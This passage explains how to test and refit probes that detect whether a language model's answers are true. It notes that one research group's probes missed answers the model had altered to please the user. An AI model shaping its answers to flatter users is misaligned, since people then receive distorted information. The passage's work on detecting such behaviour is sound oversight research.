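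Testing a probe on a task missing from its training data is a harder test, but success shows only that the probe works on the tasks tried. Ying and colleagues' probes worked on several kinds of truth but failed on answers that the model had changed to please the user. If a probe fails on a new task, the practitioner can grade a few hundred answers from that task and refit it. A good score on separate answers would justify using the refitted probe for that task. A poor score could mean that the probe doesn't work there, but it could also come from too few examples or an unreliable grader.
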